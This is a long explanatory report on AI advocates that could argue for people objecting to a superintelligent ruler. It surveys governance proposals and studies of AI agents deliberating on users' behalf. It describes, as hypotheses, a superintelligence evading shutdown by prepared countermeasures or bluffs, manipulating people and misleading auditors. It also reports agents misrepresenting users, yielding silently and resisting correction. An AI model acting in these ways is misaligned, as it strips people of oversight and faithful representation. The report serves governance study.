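# Personal AI advocates for people who object to a superintelligent ruler

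## Why human objections might lose their force under a superintelligent ruler

A personal AI advocate is an AI system that takes the side of one person or group in a dispute with an authority, roughly as a lawyer does for a client. If a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human, held final authority over a society's decisions, people could still object, but it might out-argue all of them and have no need to give way to any. A capable AI on the objector's side could perhaps restore some of the balance. Nobody has tried this against a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from proposals and from partly similar cases: lawsuits that people draft with chatbots, AI systems that debate before a judge, software agents that haggle for their owners, and human defence lawyers.

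### Genies, sovereigns and rulers

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports the usual definition of superintelligence, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as any mind that far outperforms human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". OpenAI defined it differently in a policy paper that The Decoder covered in April 2026, as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". Read literally, OpenAI's definition is a problem for the idea of an AI advocate, because the ruler would still outperform a person with AI help. But the definition leaves open what happens if the advocate is as capable as the ruler. It also concerns general ability, and an objector can be less able overall and still be right about a particular fact, as when a tenant corrects an engineer about which pipe leaks.

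Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts superintelligent systems by how they take direction. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a "genie" as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign" as one that acts on its own judgement in pursuit of goals that may reach far into the future. The guide treats the difference largely as one of oversight, or how much say people keep in what the system does. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, adds that a genie can check with its user before and during a task if it notices an ambiguity. The entry also says people might still want a sovereign because a genie remains a temptation to whoever commands it for as long as it is in use.

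The line between a genie and a sovereign is thin, as Bostrom recognised. A sovereign could aim to do whatever people would have commanded, which would make it behave much like a genie. A sovereign also doesn't have to govern anybody. The reading-group guide counts an AI that works independently in an office as one. Here, "ruler" means more narrowly a superintelligent sovereign that holds final authority over a society's decisions, with nobody above it to hear an appeal.

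Human objections might lose their force even under a ruler that is not hostile. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a much milder arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has a limited mandate, humans can override it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. The paper also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The arrangement still fails four of six tests drawn mostly from political theory, because of the gap in ability between the system and humans. Better institutions might repair two of those failures. The other two bear directly on objections, because they concern whether people can follow the reasons for a decision and whether they can effectively contest it.

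### The valley and the reservoir

Suppose a ruler decides to flood a valley for a reservoir. Towns downstream need the water, and the ruler judges this to be the best site. A resident objects because their family members are buried there.

The resident may be supplying information. Perhaps the graves have no markers and the survey missed them, or the survey listed them but nobody recorded that the family still holds ceremonies there. The American philosopher John Dewey thought this kind of knowledge indispensable. In the 1920s the writer Walter Lippmann argued that modern societies had become too complex for ordinary citizens and that qualified experts should decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy*, Dewey replied that experts have their own biases and need correction from the people who live with the results. He thought voting and discussion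 at least show those in charge where people are being hurt. Dewey also expected experts to become a class with separate interests, which is a reason to keep listening to the public even when the experts began well.

An objection can also supply an argument that the decision-maker has missed. Suppose the ruler knew about the graves but thought the loss was small because workers could move the remains. The resident might answer that the family's tie is to the ground as much as to the bones, so the plan misjudges what the family would lose. The resident would then be pointing out a mistake in how the ruler weighed facts it already had.

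The resident can also apply pressure by refusing to leave, persuading the neighbours to refuse too, going to court, or campaigning against whoever approved the dam. An authority that has heard the facts and rejected the argument may still give way because going ahead has become too much trouble.

An objection's corrective force is its power to get a wrong decision changed. If the reservoir really is the best choice, all things considered, a blockade that stops it is powerful but corrects nothing. Good information and good arguments tend to help most when the decision is mistaken, whereas pressure works equally well whether the objectors are right or merely stubborn. But a sound argument with no pressure behind it is easy to ignore, which is why legal systems attach duties to hearing complaints. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists what such a system needs when AI is involved in the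 decision: a visible way to challenge it, a prompt and impartial reconsideration that is "more than theatrical", a duty to respond to substantial points, and a remedy. Impartiality is the hardest of these to provide under a ruler with final authority, because only the body that made the decision is entitled to reconsider it.

### Humans as seen by ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer illustrates the gap between humans and a superintelligence by imagining that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and that the humans write memoirs about it. In one memoir, the humans may only tell the ants things, not act in the world. They learn to convey where food and predators are, although a warning sometimes comes to ants that cannot get away. When a fungus strikes, the humans understand infectious disease but cannot explain it to an ant,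 and they watch the colonies suffer.

In another memoir, the ants fare worse. The humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants would surely object if they understood, but they cannot conceive of an anteater farm, so they never do. Conitzer is writing about how to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, but the same difficulty applies to objections, which are a kind of late instruction. The resident of the valley can object to the flood because they can recognise one, but if the reservoir is part of a larger scheme that no human can understand, they cannot object to the scheme.

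### Information the ruler may already have

A very capable ruler might know what the resident will say about the dam before the resident has heard of it. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one participant describes a system that asks a person for feedback only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. The participant argues that little is lost if the predictions are accurate, and that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve actual people at all. The reply in the same discussion is that people may still matter for setting direction. A system can be superb at answering well-specified questions while pursuing something that nobody should want, and becoming better at answering them would not correct its goal.

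Conitzer's memoirs describe a version of rule by prediction in which humans have given up talking to ants about anything difficult. They have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council is divided, and engineers acting on its rulings accelerate ants to nearly the speed of light so that the ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, because an ant that could grasp the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

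Burial is more familiar than relativistic travel, and a ruler's guesses about it could be very good. But its mistakes could be hard to catch. *Superintelligence 15* considers a genie that describes its plan before acting, so that people can refuse. The genie has to summarise because the future is too large to describe in a conversation, and it will mention the graves only if it suspects that they matter. If it is wrong about someone's values and doesn't know how, it will leave out the detail that would have made the person protest. Asking people for objections is therefore a weak safeguard if the ruler also writes the summary.

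The resident might also know something the ruler does not, namely what it is like to be human. Conitzer raises the possibility of an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual respect but lacks this knowledge, much as a colour scientist raised in a black-and-white room would not know what it is like to see red. What it is like to lose a parent's grave would then be real information that only people have. Conitzer presents this as one of several scenarios, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have such a blind spot.

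### Arguments that nobody can check

An objector must be able to follow the reasoning behind a decision to find the flaw in it. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the access or tools to read, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not follow even if they saw every step. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program was opaque because its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the tool's limits but could not compel disclosure. A 200-page judicial opinion is also hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader think in similar ways.

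Rost expects that people will normally be unable to understand a superintelligence, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that they cannot. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a similar possibility for courts, where AI judges' opinions might rest on reasoning in a language that only AI systems can read. The resident of the valley might then receive a polite answer that the ruler considered the graves and the valley is still the best site, and nobody could tell whether that was true. Rost concedes that if the only barrier is opacity, it is an engineering problem that better tools for reading AI systems could solve.

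How much force human objections lose depends on how far the AI's understanding exceeds people's. Conitzer describes a smaller gap, in which the AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. In that case, he says, people with enough effort and help "could still usefully weigh in". But he is not confident that AI would stop at that level, and points out that people still have a poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

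Grace (2023), on the AI Impacts blog, thinks the ant comparison misleads for a different reason. Ants could do useful work for us. Grace roughly estimates that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, less than a human sweeper would cost. Our inability to tell ants what we want stops us from hiring them, whereas AI systems can talk to us. Grace adds that a useful exchange doesn't require both sides to share all the concepts of the smarter one. Being able to tell ants "leave the house and we won't kill you" would greatly improve our relations with them.

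Grace's point seems right, and it gives good reason to think that people could always state an objection. A superintelligence would perfectly understand a simple message such as "Do not flood this valley." But the point gives much less reason to think that people could win the argument that followed, or know whether they had deserved to lose it.

The resident could lose the argument and still have an objection. Rost draws on what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows best has a right to command. The resident can accept that the ruler is better at choosing where to build reservoirs and still deny that this gives it the right to flood the graves.

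### Pressure on something that does not need you

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, observes that legal pressure through licences, liability and sanctions depends on the state's power to compel. It adds that a superintelligence might foresee and neutralise any attempt to constrain it, or manipulate people into compliance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers ways people might hope to intervene after a superintelligence exists, such as withholding resources it needs or switching it off, and finds none of them convincing. The system could, for instance, prepare measures that take effect if anyone attempts a shutdown, or bluff about having done so.

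Economic pressure may last longer. Grace thinks people could remain useful in a number of niches for some time after AI becomes very powerful. Anyone useful has something to withhold. But Grace also accepts that we will eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us.

Even where the gap is small, a formal right to object can depend on pressure from elsewhere. In the European Union, national parliaments can force the European Commission to review a draft law if objections carrying a third of their votes arrive within eight weeks. The Commission may then keep the draft unchanged. Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, when twelve of them challenged a proposed regulation on collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the Council, where member governments vote. It did not accept the parliaments'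 objections. Rost concludes that the challenge worked only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

Rost also observes that safeguards can fail together. Ordinarily, one check can make up for the failure of another. A central bank that explains itself badly must still testify before legislators, who can replace its leaders. But when the overseen party is vastly more capable than its overseers, every check weakens at once, because each relies on the overseers being able to judge that party's performance. Objections seem vulnerable in the same way. A resident who cannot tell whether the ruler's answer is honest also cannot tell whether a long refusal to leave is worth the sacrifice.

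These arguments don't prove that a ruler would ignore people. Rost leaves open the possibility that a sufficiently capable system would, on reflection, accept correction because trust makes governing easier. With such a ruler, the resident would have less need to apply pressure and would depend more on communicating the facts and the argument.

### What an advocate would do, and from where

Rost assumes a single superintelligent system in the analysis but notes that some of the results would change if several systems checked one another. Advocates could be one form of such checking. An advocate is an AI system assigned to a person or group, its principal, to state, refine and argue for their objections.

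The advocate states an objection by turning what the principal feels and half says into a claim that the ruler has to register, including who is buried in the valley, which ceremonies the family holds there, and what the family could and could not accept. Sharpening the objection takes more independence. The advocate might study the comparison of sites, discover that a lower dam would leave the burial ground dry, and advise the principal to drop a weaker complaint about traffic. Pressing the objection means meeting deadlines, responding to the ruler's answers, finding the other families with graves in the valley, and pointing out when the ruler has dodged the question.

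How much this helps the resident depends on the advocate's role. The advocate might try to persuade the ruler, which is the easiest arrangement to set up but depends entirely on the ruler's willingness to change its mind. It might instead argue against the ruler before human judges. The ruler's goodwill would then matter less, provided that it obeys the verdict, but the judges must be able to tell the better case from the more persuasive one while understanding less than either side. The advocate could also bargain, perhaps agreeing to the reservoir in return for a smaller lake and a new burial ground, and the outcome would then depend on what the family can withhold. Lastly, the advocate could have the power to veto the decision. This would protect the resident most, but it would also let one family, or one mistaken advocate, cut off the water supply of several towns.

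Giving human judges the last word, or advocates a veto, would take back part of the ruler's final authority. Somebody would have to arrange that before the ruler could refuse, or get its consent. An advocate who only persuades or bargains can leave that authority formally intact. The following cases, from proposals for universal AI representatives to the work of appointed defence lawyers, each test one or more of these four positions. None of them has a superintelligence on the other side.

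## Proposals to give every person an AI representative

The schemes closest to a personal advocate had other purposes, such as helping voters compromise, keeping an executive in check or making everyday bargaining cheaper. Each one's value to someone like the resident of the valley depends on who provides the AI, how strong it is, who hears it, and what happens if it wins.

### A congress the size of the electorate

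*Constituency-sized AI congress?* (Helm-Burger, 2024), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes one of the simplest schemes in a few sentences. Every member of a constituency would have a debate agent trained on their preferences and values. The agents would argue with one another at superhuman speed for a fixed time and present the best compromises they had found, and the constituents would then vote on them. The post leaves open who would build the agents.

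Helm-Burger thought this could bring politics closer to direct democracy, with less need for elected politicians and for votes that bundle many issues together. Lavi (2025) has the same goal and, in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes assigning each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate.

One reader of Helm-Burger's post pointed out that people's wishes often conflict. Many want cheaper housing but no new building near them. An agent could act as a delegate, which repeats what the person says, or as a trustee, which argues for what it judges to be in the person's interest. A delegate would oppose the flats next door, while a trustee might support them. The reader also expected the agents' negotiations to become too complex for people to audit. Helm-Burger answered that people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. That would make an agent easier to check, though probably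 a worse negotiator. In the valley, a blunt agent would keep repeating that the graves must stay dry. A strategic one might drop the family's other complaints in exchange for a lower dam, and the family would have to work out whether the agent had given away too much.

A later version appears in a comment below Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay on whether personal AIs could stop people from slowly losing influence as institutions come to run on AI. In this version, the government gives each citizen an equally powerful AI adjusted to their values, and the AIs debate under set rules in a parliament as large as the population. The commenter insists on equal power because in an open market the wealthy could buy smarter and more numerous AIs, and reckless people could get ahead by supervising theirs less. Equal power would therefore require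 a ban on the open market, which the commenter suggests could come from the government or from a well-meaning coalition of AIs or "singleton" (a single AI in overall control).

Citizens would then be equal to one another, but whoever enforced the ban would have to be stronger than all of them. An AI as good as the neighbours' would be little help to the resident in a complaint against the enforcer.

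### Delegates for people who are losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies, states and cultures could drift away from human interests even if no AI ever seizes power and every AI system does what its operators ask. These institutions have mostly served people because they needed people's work and participation, and that need shrinks as AI replaces both. The paper recommends developing AI delegates that can advocate for people "with high fidelity" and keep up with the competition that is displacing humans. This recommendation is one line in a list that also includes faster democratic processes and better forecasting tools. It does not specify who would provide the delegates or who would have to listen to them.

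According to the same paper, giving people more influence over the state would probably not be enough, because their wishes can drift too. If an AI-driven culture had persuaded the resident that graves do not matter, a faithful delegate would have no reason to object. In a later essay, Kulveit concludes that personal representatives would help only slightly, partly because companies and states would have stronger ones.

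Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. In *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Greenblatt argued that most of the problem would go away if everyone had their own competitive and loyal AI representative before people lost their power. The representatives would give people advice and also act directly on their instructions.

The timing matters because such a representative helps people use power they already have. One commenter asked what it could do for a menial worker whom robots outclass at everything. That worker might get excellent advice but would still have no leverage, meaning nothing to withhold, impose or block if others ignored the worker's objection.

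The commenter also doubted that a loyal representative for everyone could survive politically. Some central body would have to train the AIs and pay for their computing. A government could reasonably ask the AIs to put its laws before the people they represent, and could then rewrite the laws. Someone else replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that while some factions would try to corrupt the scheme, others would have reasons to protect it. This is a fair answer for a country with several centres of power, but under a single ruler there may be no rival faction to defend the scheme.

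Another participant thought that representatives loyal only to their own principals would fail to coordinate, and that this could lead to war. Greenblatt's short proposal doesn't include a closing vote like Helm-Burger's, so it depends on existing ways of settling disputes.

### Rival AIs that inform on one another

In the 2023 WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin argues that the only method that has ever worked to restrain powerful people is to set members of the elite against each other in courts, markets, science and elections, with "lawyer vs. lawyer" as one example. He argues that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, but another AI might be quick enough.

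Brin would encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity and keep a core part of itself, a "soul kernel", in a specific piece of hardware, so that others could verify which AI had done what. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. People, institutions and other AIs would refuse to deal with any AI that could not prove its identity, and an AI could lose its kernel through legal proceedings. Brin declines to design the court that would hear the accusations. This is a large gap, because rewarding accusations also encourages false ones unless somebody can tell which are true.

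These rivals are not personal advocates, because nobody assigns them to represent a particular person. The resident would get help only if some AI expected a reward for exposing the mistake about the graves. The scheme also needs independent competitors. In a July blog post, Brin (2023) ruled out rivalry among AIs controlled by a single corporation or politburo.

Brin's later *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether ruling AIs might choose to keep rivals. It argues that open competition has found more errors and created more wealth than hierarchies have, and that clever AIs would notice. They might also suspect, from the absence of visible alien civilisations, that concentrated power usually ends in stagnation. Brin imagines a loose "overmind" that makes the rules and repairs the worst damage but otherwise leaves the competitors alone. This gives a ruler a reason to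 tolerate critics in general, but less reason to yield to a particular critic about a particular reservoir. The ruler could also change its policy of allowing rivals.

### Equal AI for legislators

*Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of the online book *Liberty by Design*, contains the most specific remedy. The book, written in 2025, assumes that developers have made AI safe and obedient to its users. It addresses the risk of a human president who commands a superintelligent executive branch and no longer needs civil servants or soldiers who might refuse an order.

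The chapter proposes a law giving every member of the US Congress access to AI as strong as the executive's best, with as much computing power in total. Congress's AIs would read all inputs and outputs of the executive's AIs, including their written reasoning, minute by minute. If they found the executive acting unconstitutionally, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the executive's computing, since fast AIs could do years' worth of damage during a month's delay.

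The chapter recommends giving ordinary citizens weaker, open-source AI that is good enough to help them hold their own against the government but not to build weapons of mass destruction. Each citizen would also have a guaranteed computing budget that they could not sell or give away. The resident's own AI would therefore be outclassed, and the resident would need a member of Congress to take up the case with a better AI.

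Schneier (2025) argues in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that an executive can easily change an AI model's instructions, whereas a civil service doing the same work is large, unwieldy and slow to redirect. This is a reason to want legislators' AI to be independent. Legislatures already use AI, though not always their own. Schneier (2025) reports in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that the French government produced a model to help Parliament consider amendments. An executive that supplies the tool legislators use to examine its proposals could adjust that tool just as easily.

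Cutting off computing power works only against an executive that depends on Congress for money. A superintelligent ruler would presumably control its own budget and power stations. The proposal is better suited to preventing such a ruler from emerging than to helping people already living under one.

### An advocate that bargains

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which the Cosmos Institute published, uses the phrase "personal advocate" in the sense closest to this report's. Krier, who leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, calls the advocate a "fiduciary extension" of its principal, the person it represents. A fiduciary has a duty to put another person's interests first, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. The advocate would learn its principal's circumstances and values and then negotiate with other people's agents.

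The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts privately if bargaining takes little enough time and money. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, lists three obstacles: finding the right people, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Obadia envisages AI agents as "faithful representatives" that do all this quickly and cheaply. In the valley, agents for the downstream towns could offer the families money, a new burial ground or a lower dam, and agents for the families could compare the offers overnight. Success would mean a contract that both sides accept. But the ruler has little reason to offer good terms if it can flood the valley without a contract.

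*Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (Sosebee, 2026) discusses how to build the kind of advocate Krier describes. One method is to give a general-purpose model written information about the principal's values whenever it acts. Another is to train the model on data about those values, perhaps with a specification written for that person. Sosebee adds that either way, the advocate needs a maintenance system to keep it up to date. A family that refused any reservoir in January might accept a smaller one by June, and an advocate that missed the change would still be arguing for the family's old position.

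Sosebee offers this as a framework for discussion and regards the problem of fitting AI to individual values as largely unsolved. The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes a more definite technical plan in *Guardian Angels*. The model would be continually updated and would ask the user questions, so that it learns to imitate the user's values and preferences. Gwern wants it to amplify the user rather than replace them. Others have proposed user-controlled "agent advocates" for people dealing with large online platforms.

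### Help with understanding, or a substitute for it

In the mid-2010s, philosophers considered pairing each citizen with a private algorithm as a response to "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. The argument was that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the reasons for them. Complex algorithms make both harder, even when they produce better decisions.

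Biomedical enhancement of human reasoning, one possible remedy, would still leave the algorithms too complicated for people to follow. Drugs or implants that raised everyone to the level of the cleverest people would mainly reduce the gap between humans. Merging minds with machines might go further, but it could leave no distinct individual whose participation needed protecting.

A private AI assistant seemed more practical, but it had three problems. Large organisations would still have more data. Most people could not build their own assistant, so they would have to trust the experts who built it. People might also rely on the assistant instead of understanding things themselves. Human-computer chess teams, a popular model of partnership at the time, gave some evidence for this last worry. Strong players could handicap their teams by overruling the program too readily, and the most successful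 teams tended to defer to it.

One answer, though not a very convincing one here, is that a person's mind can extend into the tools they use, so an assistant's understanding is partly the person's own. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator gets the right answer without having followed the steps, and a resident could likewise win a case about the dam without understanding the argument. This lack of understanding matters less if the aim is to correct a wrong decision, since the graves would still be saved from flooding, but it matters a great deal if the aim is for people to govern themselves.

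### One ruler or many powers

| Proposal | Source and strength of the AI | Who hears it | Result of winning | Intended setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI congress | Source open; trained on each voter's values | Other agents, then voters | A place on the ballot | A democracy |
| Giant parliament | Government; equal for all citizens | The other representatives | Left open | A government or AI singleton that bans competing AIs |
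| AI delegates | Source open; able to keep up with competitors | Left open | Left open | Many drifting institutions |
| Rival AIs | Separate AIs of roughly equal strength | Rivals, the public and an undesigned court | Lost trust, business or hosting | Many competing powers |
| AI for legislators | Guaranteed by law; equal to the executive's | Congress | Suspension of the executive's computing | A human-led executive with superintelligence |
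| Bargaining advocate | Tuned by its user; highly competent | Other people's agents | A contract | Many agents |

Nearly all of these schemes assume that power is divided. Krier compares talking about advanced AI as a single entity to talking about "Finance" that way. The giant parliament could exist under one ruling AI, but the ruler's job would then be to keep the representatives equal, and the comment does not explain how they would overrule it. Other writers would place delegates inside a superintelligence's own decision procedure instead of giving each person an outside advocate.

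A paper by the Australian Renaissance Party proposes a single ruler, a "sovereign artificial intelligence" that would make policy from national statistics and talk directly to every citizen who wants to be heard. Elected representatives would advise it about anything the data don't capture. Citizens would not get AIs of their own, because they could talk to the ruler themselves.

### Could the ruler write the objection itself?

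That design suggests an objection to having advocates at all, which is that a ruler cleverer than any of them would make them redundant. The ruler could think of every argument an advocate could, and probably better ones, so it could write the resident's best objection itself and weigh it fairly.

A clever ruler makes the advocate useless only if it also knows what the advocate knows, takes the trouble to look for a person's objections, and is open about what it finds. People must also have some way of knowing that it did all this.

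The ruler might not know everything that a person's advocate knows. Krier wants people to have complete privacy and control over what their advocate learns about them. A resident might tell a private advocate, but not the authority that plans to flood the land, which ancestor's grave matters most or how small the lake would have to be for the family to accept it. The ruler might not be able to work out such things through intelligence alone, although it could guess many of them if it predicts people well.

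The ruler might also lack a motive to argue against its own decisions. If it had compared 500 sites and chosen the valley, it could build the best case against that choice but might see no reason to spend the effort, whereas an advocate would have that job. Brin's rewards for exposing rivals are based on the same idea. This reply is strong when the ruler cares more about finishing the reservoir than about finding its own mistakes. It is weaker when the ruler welcomes correction, as Rost thought possible. Such a ruler could assign a copy of itself to argue for the family, and the copy would be more capable than any outside advocate, but the ruler would still decide when the copy had argued for long enough.

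An advocate's motive also cannot make up for a lack of ability. An advocate less capable than the ruler can help with mistakes that are easier to notice than to avoid, such as a cemetery missing from the survey. It probably could not help with a subtle error in a forecast of the region's water needs over the next century.

A ruler that finds a good objection may still keep quiet about it, perhaps to avoid delaying the dam. An advocate has no such reason for silence, but it has to discover what the ruler is hiding. With the access that *Rapid fire governance* demands for Congress, an advocate could read the ruler's working papers and might find a memo about the graves. Without it, the advocate would see only the published summary and would have to rediscover the problem. Even full access might not be enough if the ruler is so much more capable that it can write papers that mislead the advocate,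 which is one reason Brin wants the rivals to be roughly equal. This reply would fail if the ruler reliably published the strongest case against each of its decisions, but people would need some way of knowing that it was doing so.

People need to check the ruler's decisions even if it is diligent and honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 decisions by the ruler are wrong, and that an advocate objects to 12 of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, to 8 of the 80 right ones. Of its 20 objections, 12 are sound, so a decision it objects to has a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for decisions overall. Of the 80 decisions it doesn't object to, 8 are wrong, which is a 10% chance. The advocate can therefore give people information they could not get from the ruler's assurances, even if it is far less intelligent than the ruler.

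This works only if the advocate's mistakes differ from the ruler's. Krier expects many agents to derive from the same few models. An advocate built on the same model as the ruler might share its blind spots and object to only 2 of the 20 wrong decisions, while still objecting to 8 of the right ones. A decision would then have a 20% chance of being wrong whether or not the advocate objected, so people would learn nothing from the advocate. *Rapid fire governance* proposes having several independently developed AIs audit one another to make a shared failure less likely.

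People would also need a record of how often the advocate had been right. They could build one from claims that can eventually be checked, as when divers find graves that the ruler had said were not there. The claim that the valley was the best of 500 dam sites would be much harder to check, because nobody would build the other 499 dams.

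## AI that speaks for absent or outnumbered people

An AI advocate has to put a person's objection into words before arguing for it, and it may misstate the objection. It might weaken it or replace it with a cleverer one that the person doesn't hold. Researchers have begun to test this in online discussions that the person doesn't attend, and in small groups where one junior member disagrees with several senior ones.

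### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions on behalf of people who are not present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT* how they built the site and how well it represents its users. By late May 2026 it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and writes what it learns into a plain text memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions are to state the user's position in the first sentence, not to hedge, and to say so if the memory gives no clear signal. Users can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

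Next, the agents look for a statement that the group can share. An agent that thinks an important position is missing can write a candidate statement, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The site chooses the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares each candidate with each of the others. Agents can add candidates at any time, and the site puts each new one in the middle of an absent agent's list until that agent returns to rank it. If someone proposed flooding the valley while the family's agent was away, the site would temporarily count that agent as neutral.

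Users can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that an AI model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

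Giving the agents more information about their users did not seem to help. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the other agents' (a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship). The problem also did not seem to come from one particular model, since agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the model's default view of a topic instead of the user's.

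The evidence for interviews is thin because only 33 opinions were written after an interview, while 766 were written from memory. People who complete an interview may also have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, since people often agree.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a more direct test in a Stanford class. Thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals and later trained personal agents by talking to them. The agents then voted on the same proposals and matched their students 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched on all ten. One of their students had asked for the most difficult and controversial questions, and the other had told the agent to argue back. Two successes can't establish a method, but they suggest that the right questions matter more than the amount of information.

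Suppose the resident of the valley has told an agent about their love of family and tradition but has never mentioned the graves. Working only from what it remembers, the agent might write that development should respect local heritage. The resident would agree, but so would thousands of other people, and the ruler could satisfy that objection by putting up a plaque. The decision might change if the ruler knew that the graves are unmarked and lie below the planned waterline, and that the family still holds ceremonies there.

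An interview about the reservoir could bring these facts out, but the agent would choose the questions. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health online, and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If the agent asked the resident only about compensation, it would probably record an objection about money.

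### What a consensus leaves out

A well-stated objection can still disappear when the agents combine their views. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a single statement, using ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's method was the most representative, but the judges rated it only 2.2 and 1.5 on the second measure, where 2 means a general direction without specifics.

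A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific did better on that measure, scoring 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade one quality against the other, because a statement that names who must do what gives people something to reject. The size of the trade-off is unclear because the two judges disagreed. One rated the specific statement more representative than a standard AI summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%, compared with 93% for the site's own method.

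Either way, the aim is a statement that most participants can support. In the valley, that might be "The reservoir should go ahead with proper respect for local heritage." The downstream towns could accept this, but the reservoir would still flood the graves. An unusual objection would be less likely to get lost if it were published alongside the consensus statement, as a dissenting opinion is with a court judgment. Ordinary summaries can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had AI models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than it represented everyone else.

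Agents can also give in to one another. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four AI models after agents had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the models, some agents still carried an internal trace of the premise they had stopped stating. Other agents never object at all. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes a simulated constitutional debate in which one agent, the "Hegemon", had the role of adversary. With two of the models used in the debate, its proposals were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones before it started.

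In the Stanford class, the agents also met in a simulated legislature, where one switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. The student suspected she hadn't told it enough to defend her position under pressure. The resident would likewise need to tell their agent that the family would refuse any sum of money, not just that they oppose the flood.

### Corrections that users rarely make

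Habermolt relies on users to catch such mistakes, but of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. A family about to lose its graves would have more reason to check. But the more an agent does, the more there is to check, and correcting its memory doesn't change what it has already said elsewhere. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its underlying model.

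Users made few complaints. Low and colleagues describe 12 exchanges in which users told an agent what it had got wrong. Some wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure, which the instruction not to hedge may partly explain. Others wanted to add a position that the agent had left out. One user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying", and asked for simpler language.

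Nine of the twelve exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, the agent had argued for world government, and the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent's new draft conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Similarly, an agent that had wrongly accepted the reservoir on the resident's behalf might add a respectful sentence about the ceremonies but still accept the reservoir.

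### Delegates, trustees and the model's own opinions

Sometimes an agent deliberately departs from a person's view, acting as a trustee who serves their interests instead of a delegate who repeats their words. The politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

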